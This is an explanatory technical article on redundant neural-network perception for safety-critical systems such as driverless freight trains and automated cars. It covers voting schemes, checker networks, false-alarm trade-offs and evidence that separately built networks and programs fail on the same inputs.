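Real obstacles are much rarer than any one handwritten digit in the test. Suppose a camera takes 10 million images and 1,000 of them contain an obstacle. The main network misses 50 obstacles, and the checker detects 25 of those. If the checker also reports a non-existent obstacle on 1% of clear images, it gives about 100,000 false warnings. Stopping at these warnings is then worthwhile only if a missed obstacle does at least 4,000 times as much harm as a needless stop. A fatal collision may well do that much more harm than a short delay, but sudden braking on a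 motorway can also cause a collision.

### A freight train with cautious voting

Gleirscher and colleagues apply cautious voting to a freight train that travels at up to 120 km/h with no staff on board. Each detection module has one channel with a neural network and another with conventional image processing. The channels have separate cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring, and they exchange no data.

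A voter combines the outputs using these rules:

- If either channel reports an obstacle, the voter reports an obstacle.
- If both channels report an obstacle, the voter uses the shorter distance.
- If the channels disagree for a longer period, the voter also signals an error.

For example, if one channel reports an obstacle at 400 metres and the other at 350, the voter outputs 350. If one channel then stops reporting the obstacle, the voter continues to report it. The train can therefore brake immediately, and the system treats a channel as unreliable only if the disagreement lasts.

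The dangerous error is reporting "no obstacle" when there is one. The researchers accept a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one such error in 10 million hours, which corresponds to safety integrity level (SIL) 3 on a scale from 1 to 4. They consider this strict enough because a freight-train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger-train collision.

In their example, each channel misses 4% of obstacles. Published results suggest that neither kind of channel can yet get below 2%. If the channels miss obstacles independently, the probability that both miss the same one is 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. The train encounters an obstacle or degraded camera images twice every 24 hours, so the hazard rate for one module is

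2/24 × 0.0016 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

This is more than 1,000 times the tolerable rate. The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not follow from its own inputs but is also far too high.

The researchers therefore combine three modules and brake as soon as the modules no longer all agree. The train then continues towards an obstacle only if all six channels miss it:

2/24 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

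This is about 300 times lower than the tolerable rate, but it depends on the channels missing obstacles independently. Separate hardware makes hardware faults more likely to be independent, but fog or snow can blind both cameras in a module at once. The design relies on at least one channel detecting that its images have become featureless or turned into noise, which triggers an emergency stop.

The researchers propose a χ² test to check whether the two channels analyse images in similar ways. Software identifies the pixels each channel needed to reach its result, and the test checks whether the two sets are statistically independent. If they are not, engineers retrain the network or change its structure. The researchers report no results from this test. If all six channels missed even one obstacle in 830,000 for a shared reason, the hazard rate would exceed the limit.

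The railway standard EN 50129 accepts this kind of redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, not against errors from imperfect training. The researchers therefore propose certifying the detector under ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that covers both.

The calculation also leaves out needless stops. Any of the six channels can stop the train, so if each reported a nonexistent obstacle once every 100 hours, the train would stop needlessly about every 17 hours.

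### How often a cautious system would stop

Duplex networks can disagree much more often than that. The traffic-sign networks in *DeepDyve* disagreed on 1.25% of fault-free images. At 30 frames a second, a camera takes 108,000 images an hour, so the comparator would raise 1,350 false alarms an hour, too many for a car to stop after each one and still make much progress.

A persistence filter raises an alarm only if the disagreement lasts for a set number of frames. If frames were independent, the probability of three disagreements in a row would be 0.0125³, or about 2 in a million. Requiring three in a row would then reduce the alarm rate to about one every five hours.

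In practice, disagreements cluster because consecutive frames are alike. Suppose each disagreement has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. The 1,350 disagreements then form about 135 runs an hour, and 81% of those runs last at least three frames, so the filter would still raise about 109 alarms an hour. That is roughly 500 times the figure calculated for independent frames.

A longer filter removes more false alarms but delays the response. Under the same assumption, reducing false alarms to one an hour requires a 48-frame filter. The alarm then comes 1.6 seconds after the first disagreement, by which time a car at 100 km/h has travelled about 44 metres. With a three-frame filter, the car travels about 2 metres before the alarm.

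A filter also ignores most transient faults because they usually affect only one frame, so a car that acts on each frame separately may use a wrong output without any alarm. Recomputing the output avoids this when there is time. The filter is much better suited to persistent faults, such as a corrupted weight.

While the filter waits, the system still needs an output. It can use the more cautious of the two networks' outputs, as the freight train does, or keep the last output on which both networks agreed. At 30 frames a second, an output kept for three frames is a tenth of a second old.

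### Classifiers that can reject an input

Withholding an output after a disagreement removes some errors but also some correct answers. In the digit experiment by Doran and Reif, the main network misclassified 39 of 10,000 images. If the system had withheld its output in all 154 disagreements, it would have avoided 17 of those errors and given up 137 correct answers. The other 22 errors would have remained because both networks agreed on the wrong output.

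Khokhar and colleagues studied this trade-off more generally. They describe nine designs for classifiers that may reject an input, and tested seven:

- An input checker rejects unfamiliar or damaged data.
- An output checker rejects answers with low confidence.
- A safety wrapper combines the input and output checks.
- Recovery blocks try several classifiers in turn until one is confident enough.
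- Voting accepts an answer only if enough classifiers agree.
- Weighted voting gives more influence to the more reliable classifiers.
- Stacking trains another classifier to combine the answers.

They did not test watchdog timers, which flag unusually short or long runs, because the results depend on the hardware. They also left out classifiers with built-in self-checks, which common machine-learning software does not provide.

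The table shows results for two types of classifier, a random forest (which combines many decision trees) and logistic regression. The data came from computer networks under attack and from the control system of a metro train:

| Task and design | Errors before | Errors after | Inputs rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks, random forest with safety wrapper | 12.3% | 2.5% | 22.3% | 44% |
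| Network attacks, logistic regression with output checker | 24.5% | 1.7% | 62.1% | 37% |
| Metro failures, random forest with input checker | 12.6% | Under 0.1% | 12.6% | 99.6% |

In the first row, the wrapper removed about four-fifths of the errors, but the share of inputs answered correctly fell from 87.7% to 75.2%. The metro result is close to ideal, probably because the errors were easy to recognise. About 12% of the test data came from a type of failure absent from the training data, and the input checker rejected all of it.

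The output checker rejected any answer with a probability below 80%. This threshold suited some classifiers much better than others. A single decision tree always gave its answer a probability of 100%, so the checker accepted all of its answers, including the wrong ones.

The trade-off was similar for image networks. Averaged over photographs of faces, flowers and food, one network with an input checker made errors on 18.1% of images and rejected 3.2%. With an output checker, the same network made errors on 5.1% but rejected 32.7%. Voting left the fewest errors overall. The tests included altered images and types of attack or failure missing from the training data, but no hardware faults, so they measure only how well these designs handle mispredictions.

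A system can also run more networks before it stops without an answer. Aldomà, Brando and colleagues, in *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), arranged three small networks in sequence to classify German road signs. Before each network runs, another network estimates how likely its answer is to be right. If the estimate is above 0.9, the system uses that answer. Otherwise, it passes the image to the next network. If all three estimates are too low, the image goes to an external decision maker, which could be a safety measure such as slowing down or shining a light on the sign.

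The first network alone was right on 62.5% of the 12,630 test images and wrong on 37.5%. The full sequence was right on 64.1%, wrong on 7.9%, and rejected 28.0%. The first network would have classified about a quarter of the rejected images correctly.

These networks were far less accurate than the traffic-sign network in *DeepDyve*, which classified more than 97% of images correctly at full width. The experiment therefore shows that rejection can remove most errors from a poor classifier. It does not show that the combined system is ready for use in a car, because about one in nine answers on accepted images was still wrong.

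### Handing over to another driving channel

Handing over to a simple function, such as emergency braking, works only where stopping is safe. Hanselaar and colleagues propose the Safety Shell, which has several complete driving channels that can each continue the journey. They designed it mainly to handle limitations in the driving software. In one analysis they cite, these limitations caused 69% of the interruptions in supervised tests of automated cars, and faults caused 14%.

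Each channel produces a model of the car's surroundings and a planned path. An arbiter checks every path against every channel's model and estimates the risk of a collision. If a path becomes too risky, the arbiter calculates the last safe intervention time, which is how long the car can stay on that path before it must brake hard to avoid a collision.

In the tests, the arbiter treated a path as safe if at least 1.9 seconds remained. Below that, it checked for other channels with safe paths. It could switch to the second channel once 1.5 seconds remained, and to the slower third channel at 1.0 second. If no suitable channel was available and 0.4 seconds remained, it started emergency braking.

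In one test, a pedestrian is about to cross the road, but the first channel places the pedestrian too far away and plans to drive on. The second channel locates the pedestrian correctly. When 1.6 seconds remain, the arbiter keeps the first channel in control, in case the error disappears. When 1.5 seconds remain, it switches to the second channel.

This works like a persistence filter whose delay gets shorter as the danger increases. A false detection far ahead has time to disappear before the system responds, but the system responds sooner to one close to the car.

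The researchers estimate suitable switching times from how hard the car should have to brake. For a car travelling at speed *v*, with maximum braking *a*ₘ and more comfortable braking *a*, the switching time is

*t* = (*v*/2) × (1/*a* − 1/*a*ₘ)

The switching time is the difference between the two braking distances divided by the speed. At 20 m/s, with maximum braking of 8 m/s² and comfortable braking of 3.5 m/s², it is about 1.6 seconds.

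The researchers compared the Safety Shell with these designs in simulation:

- A monitor has its own perception system and starts emergency braking if it finds the planned path dangerous.
- A fused model allows the car to plan paths only through space that both perception systems consider free.
- A restricted planner checks its path against three perception systems and limits the car's movements if any of them predicts danger.

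The table shows how often the car crashed and how often it reached its destination in reasonable time. In the missed-object tests, a channel fails to detect a pedestrian or vehicle. In the false-object test, the second channel detects a pedestrian in the lane when there is none.

| Design | Object missed by first channel: crashed | Reached destination | Object missed by first two channels: crashed | Reached destination | False object: reached destination |
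|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fused model | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Restricted planner | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A second perception system prevented every crash when only the first channel missed the object. The monitor always stopped the car, braking at 8 m/s², even for a pedestrian who did not exist. The Safety Shell drove around that pedestrian and braked at only 0.2 m/s². The fused model also avoided needless stops, but in other tests it could not continue the journey when its only full planner produced a dangerous path.

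None of the designs with two perception systems could avoid hitting an object that both had missed. A third channel prevented these crashes because the researchers left it unaffected, so the result does not show how often three real channels would miss the same object.

Each channel can also rate the other's path as dangerous. In one test, the first channel missed a pedestrian and the second missed a vehicle in the next lane. The two-channel Safety Shell braked hard, let the vehicle pass, and then overtook the pedestrian. In crowded streets, such conflicts might leave the car unable to move. The researchers suggest that a remote operator could help once it has stopped.

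The simulations were favourable to all the designs because, apart from the errors the researchers introduced, every channel predicted the movements of detected objects accurately for up to three seconds. The researchers set the risk threshold partly by their own judgement of what was unreasonable, and they warn against applying the results to driving in general. They expect the Safety Shell to detect a bit flip that causes a dangerous path, but they did not test this.

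The Safety Shell also needs much more than a small checker network, because a checker that classifies road signs can trigger a stop but cannot drive the car.

### Switching to a second pair

A system that must keep working after a hardware fault can use two pairs of channels. If the outputs within the active pair differ, that pair stops sending output and the standby pair takes over.

*SafeDSE* includes this arrangement, the "dual 2-of-2", in its catalogue of safety patterns. These patterns respond to a fault in different ways:

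| Pattern | Response to a fault | Safety levels in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 pair | Stops producing outputs | SIL 3–4 |
| Dual 2-of-2 | Switches to the standby pair | SIL 3–4 |
| One channel with a backup | Switches to the backup if the first channel stops | Up to SIL 1 |
| Three versions with a vote | Uses the majority output | SIL 3–4 |

A single backup suits only less critical functions, because it takes over when the first channel stops, not when its output is wrong. The dual pair detects wrong outputs by comparing channels, but it needs four of them, one more than majority voting needs.

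The pairs also need separate hardware. *SafeDSE* assumes a fault can spread across a circuit card, because all the processor cores on it share power and a clock. It therefore places the two channels of each pair on different cards, and separates the active pair from the standby pair. The catalogue lists the dual pair as protection against random hardware faults but not against design faults. *SafeDSE* does not calculate failure rates, so a designer would still have to show that the result meets the required safety level.

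Waiting for a comparison can also slow the system down. In one of the tool's examples, a speech-processing program, the main channel had to receive the comparison result for each output before it could process the next input. The program needed at least 340 time units per input with a full second copy, but only 235 with a checker that took 30% as long as the function it checked. Allowing the comparison result to arrive one input later removed the extra delay but made the system slower to react to a fault.

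With neural networks, the standby pair may disagree as well. Suppose both pairs run copies of the same main network and checker, and a faded Stop sign makes the main network output Yield while the checker outputs Stop. If the hardware is working and both pairs receive the same image, the standby pair produces the same disagreement. Switching pairs does not resolve it, and if the standby pair also stops sending output, the system has none.

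When both pairs show the same disagreement, the image is a much more likely cause than the hardware, because independent faults are unlikely to produce the same two outputs in both pairs. The system can then keep both pairs running and respond to the difficult image by slowing down.

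## When both networks agree and are wrong

A duplex system uses an output when both networks agree on it, but both can be wrong. Suppose snow covers part of a Stop sign and both the main network and the checker output Yield. The comparator accepts the answer, and the car enters the junction without stopping. If the system reruns the network or tests the hardware only after a disagreement, it won't do either here because the outputs match.

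### Causes that affect both channels

Anything the two channels share can make them wrong together:

| Shared cause | Example | What would separate the channels |
|---|---|---|
| Camera image | Snow hides part of a sign from both networks | A second camera or another kind of sensor |
| Training data | Neither network has learned from images of level-crossing signs | Separately collected data |
| Training by imitation | The checker learns to copy the main network's mistakes | Training without the main network's outputs |
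| Software | A shared program swaps red and blue before either network receives the image | Separately written software |
| Power supply or clock | A dip in voltage disturbs both calculations | Separate supplies, or a delay between the channels |
| Memory | A faulty chip corrupts data that both networks read | Separate memory |

Removing one shared cause of error leaves the others in place. Two networks on separate chips with separate power supplies can still misread the same snow-covered sign.

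Even a rare common cause can make both channels wrong more often than independent faults do. Suppose each channel has a harmful fault in one inference in a million. If the faults are independent, they coincide in one inference in a trillion. But if one in a thousand of these faults comes from a voltage dip that disturbs both channels, both are wrong in one inference in a billion, which is 1,000 times as often.

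Faults in both channels can cause harm even if the outputs do not match. Wen, Mendonça and colleagues tested pairs of object detectors in a driving simulator (*Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, 2024). They gave both detectors the same sensor input and corrupted the weights of one, both or neither. With two healthy detectors, the car had no collisions in ten runs. With one corrupted detector, it collided in six or seven runs, and with two, in nine. The system used a detection only if both networks agreed, and otherwise left the car's speed unchanged. Many of the collisions may therefore have come from missing outputs rather than matching wrong ones.

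### Two faults that produce the same wrong class

Suppose separate random faults have made both networks wrong at once. The comparator misses the error only if both output the same wrong class. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the faulty main network outputs class *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the probability that the faulty checker does, Li and colleagues give the probability of a match as

*P* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ

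For example, if the main network outputs three wrong classes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the checker outputs them with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the two outputs match with probability 0.20 + 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.36.

The DeepDyve networks gave these results:

| Dataset | Classes | Probability of a match | One divided by the number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8.9% | 10% |
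| GTSRB | 43 | 2.77% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.87% | 1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 0.49% | 0.5% |

The last column shows what the formula would give if either network's faulty outputs were spread evenly across all the classes. The measured values are close to it, so a match becomes less likely as the number of classes grows.

Both networks also have to be faulty at the same time. If each has a harmful fault in one inference in a million, a matching pair of wrong outputs on CIFAR-10 occurs about once in 11 trillion inferences. At 40 images a second, that is about once every 8,900 years. Persistent faults overlap more often, because a second fault can occur in the other channel before the system repairs the first.

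As written, the formula uses each network's average behaviour over all images, which can understate the risk that two faulty networks give the same wrong output. Suppose half the images show dogs and half show cats, and faults always turn one into the other. Over all images, each faulty network outputs each animal half the time, so the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%. But on each image, both networks output the same wrong animal, so the true probability is 100%. Faults on CIFAR-10 often made networks confuse dogs with cats, so the true probability there may be higher than 8.9%.

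A single fault causes matching wrong outputs much more often than faults in both networks do. On CIFAR-10, the comparison missed 24% of the errors caused by faults. At one harmful fault per million inferences, these missed errors would occur about 2.7 million times as often as a match between two faulty networks.

The formula applies only to independent random faults. It does not cover a voltage dip that disturbs both channels, or two healthy networks that misread the same image. An attacker could also try to corrupt both channels so that their outputs match, though Li and colleagues consider this extremely difficult in practice.

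### How often healthy networks are wrong together

The digit experiment by Doran and Reif can be used to measure how often mispredictions coincide. Two of their convolutional networks were wrong on 0.39% and 0.42% of the test images. If these errors were independent, both networks would be wrong on about 0.0016% of images (0.39% × 0.42%).

One network was right on 99.61% of images, the other on 99.58%, and both on 99.46%. At least one was therefore right on 99.61% + 99.58% − 99.46% = 99.73%. Both were wrong on the remaining 0.27%, about 165 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

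The same calculation for other pairs gives these numbers per 10,000 images:

| Accuracy of the two networks | Both wrong, if independent | Both wrong, measured | Same wrong digit | Share of the better network's errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.61% and 99.58% (both convolutional) | 0.16 | 27 | 24 | 24 of 39 (62%) |
| 99.61% and 98.40% (convolutional and fully connected) | 0.62 | 23 | 22 | 22 of 39 (56%) |
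| 98.49% and 98.40% (both fully connected) | 2.4 | 126 | 112 | 112 of 151 (74%) |

When both networks were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong digit, so a comparator would have accepted most of these errors. Using a very different design for the second network made little difference.

### Why separately made versions fail on the same inputs

Software engineers studied this problem long before it came up with neural networks. In N-version programming, several people or teams write separate programs to the same specification, and the system compares the outputs or takes a majority vote. The method works best if the programs fail independently.

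Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed why programs may fail together even if their authors never communicate. Let θ(*x*) be the share of all the programs people might write that fail on input *x*. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

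P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability under independence. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications. They illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. If the two results were independent, both coins would land tails with probability 0.25, but the actual probability is (0.4² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.26.

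The effect is much larger when a few inputs are very hard and the rest are easy. Suppose 60 of 10,000 images are hard, and every network has a two-thirds chance of misclassifying each hard image and never misclassifies the others. Each network is then wrong on about 40 images, and two networks are both wrong on 60 × (2/3)², or about 27. Doran and Reif's two convolutional networks produced almost exactly these numbers, although their test images probably do not divide so neatly.

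Adding programs to a majority vote helps less than it would if their failures were independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, and at most 10% of programs fail on any other input. An average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. The vote needs 17 programs to bring its failure probability below one in a billion, whereas the independence formula predicts that five are enough. If more than half of all possible programs fail on an input, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong on it.

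Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs developed by different methods. If θ_A and θ_B describe which inputs are hard for methods A and B, the probability becomes

P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

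The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In theory, two different methods can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose an ordinary camera network misses 2% of pedestrians at night and none by day. A thermal camera network misses 2% by day, when warm surroundings hide people, and none at night. If half the pedestrians appear at night, each network misses 1% overall. If their errors were independent, both networks would miss 0.01% of pedestrians, but here they never miss the same one.

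Improving both versions can also make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off for debugging, which makes each program more reliable but may reduce the diversity between them. Retraining two networks on the same difficult images could have a similar effect.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They used 27 programs, nine written by students at the University of Virginia and 18 by students at the University of California, Irvine. Each program took simulated radar data and output whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million new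 inputs and compared the results with those of an extensively tested reference program.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so that would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

About half the faults appeared in two or more programs, and every shared fault the researchers had analysed appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a program compares numbers to limited precision. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. The programmers had also named similar parts of the task as the most difficult.

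Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticised the experiment. They argued that the programs were small classroom projects, that the researchers had imposed no strict development method, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. In a study by Avizienis and Lyu at the University of California, Los Angeles, developers removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

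Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the programmers had done their own testing before the 200 acceptance tests, and that the finished programs were at least as reliable as those in the Los Angeles studies that published failure rates. They also pointed out that counting identical faults misses some shared failures, because different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. The six-program study had not tested whether failures were independent. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a later NASA experiment with 20 programs, with Kelly among the researchers, that did test this and also rejected independence.

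Their reply is convincing on independence, but the experiment does not show that N-version programming is useless, and Knight and Leveson never claimed this. Groups of three programs failed on an average of 0.004% of inputs, compared with 0.07% for the average single program. The experiment also tested versions of only one small program, so it does not establish how often failures coincide in others. Lyu and two colleagues still called the question debatable in a later study, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

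Language models have recently made it much cheaper to write several versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the method again. Versions written by the same model may share its usual mistakes.

### Shared errors between neural networks

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, measured how strongly the errors of two networks are correlated. The correlation ρ is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both networks are wrong on exactly the same images. If each network is wrong with a small probability *p*, then

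P(both wrong) ≈ ρ*p* + *p*²

The researchers trained pairs of small networks on handwritten letters and on the photographs in CIFAR-10, and varied what the two networks had in common:

| What differed between the networks | Correlation, letters | Correlation, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random starting weights | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Architecture and the method of choosing starting weights | 0.71 | 0.74 |
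| Training images | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| All of these | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Changing the architecture had almost no effect on the correlation between the two networks' errors. Training them on separate images helped more, but the errors remained far from independent. If each network is wrong on 1% of images and the correlation (ρ) is 0.58, both are wrong on about 0.59% of images, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent.

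The correlation was highest when both networks were confident. It was about 1 among the eighth of images with the highest combined confidence, even for networks that differed in every respect, and about 0.25 among the least confident eighth. Some of the apparent errors made with high confidence may be wrong labels in the test data. Even so, a system that withholds uncertain answers would probably not catch many of the errors that both networks share.

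Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train networks to make different mistakes by adding a penalty when one network assigned a high probability to the other's wrong answer. On the letters, a strong penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty reduced the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the two networks' combined answer by almost one percentage point.

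Giving each network a different view of the same object reduced the correlation much further. In a test with three-dimensional digits, five networks that each saw the digit from a different angle had an average correlation of about 0.25. These networks were much less accurate than those in the other tests, at 70% to 82%, so the comparison is rough.

A correlation of 0.25 is still too high for many safety calculations. In the freight-train detector, it would raise the share of obstacles that both channels of a module miss from 0.16% to about 1.1%. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

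More recent measurements suggest that a network and a copy of it share even more errors. Mason-Williams and colleagues found in 2025 that distillation can make a student network copy more of its teacher's mistakes. In 2026, Saha and colleagues tested a 4-bit copy of a network. Comparing the copy with the original could have exposed at most 265 errors in 9,000 answers, no matter how many errors the original made.

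### Consistency or diversity

A checker that is highly consistent with the main network is better at detecting hardware faults but exposes fewer mispredictions, because a comparison can expose a misprediction only when the networks disagree. DeepDyve's traffic-sign networks disagree on 1.25% of images, so comparing them can expose mispredictions on at most that share.

A more diverse checker can expose more mispredictions, but it also disagrees with the main network more often. In a fault detector, these disagreements all count as false alarms, even when the checker is right and the main network has misread the sign. A system designed to find mispredictions would count those cases as successes.

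Among the digit networks, the convolutional checker, which was similar to the main network, disagreed with it on 30 images and exposed 15 of the main network's 39 errors. The fully connected checker disagreed on 154 images but exposed only 17 errors. Nearly all of the 124 extra disagreements came from the checker's own mistakes. A different checker is useful only if it is right on images that the main network gets wrong.

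The best design depends on what the comparison is for:

| Purpose | Suitable checker | Response to a disagreement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hardware faults | A close imitation of the main network on separate hardware | Rerun the main network or test its hardware | Accepts most mispredictions |
| Detecting mispredictions | An accurate network with different training data, or preferably a different sensor or method | Take the more cautious answer or withhold the output | Disagrees more often when the main network is right |

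The response has to suit the purpose too. In DeepDyve, a diverse checker would add reruns without correcting any mispredictions.

A system that needs protection against both hardware faults and mispredictions can use a separate mechanism for each. Each channel could check its own hardware with checksums and a close copy of its network, while the two channels use different sensors and methods to interpret the scene. If both channels pass their hardware checks but disagree about an obstacle, a misprediction is more likely than a hardware fault, and the system can slow down without first rerunning either network.
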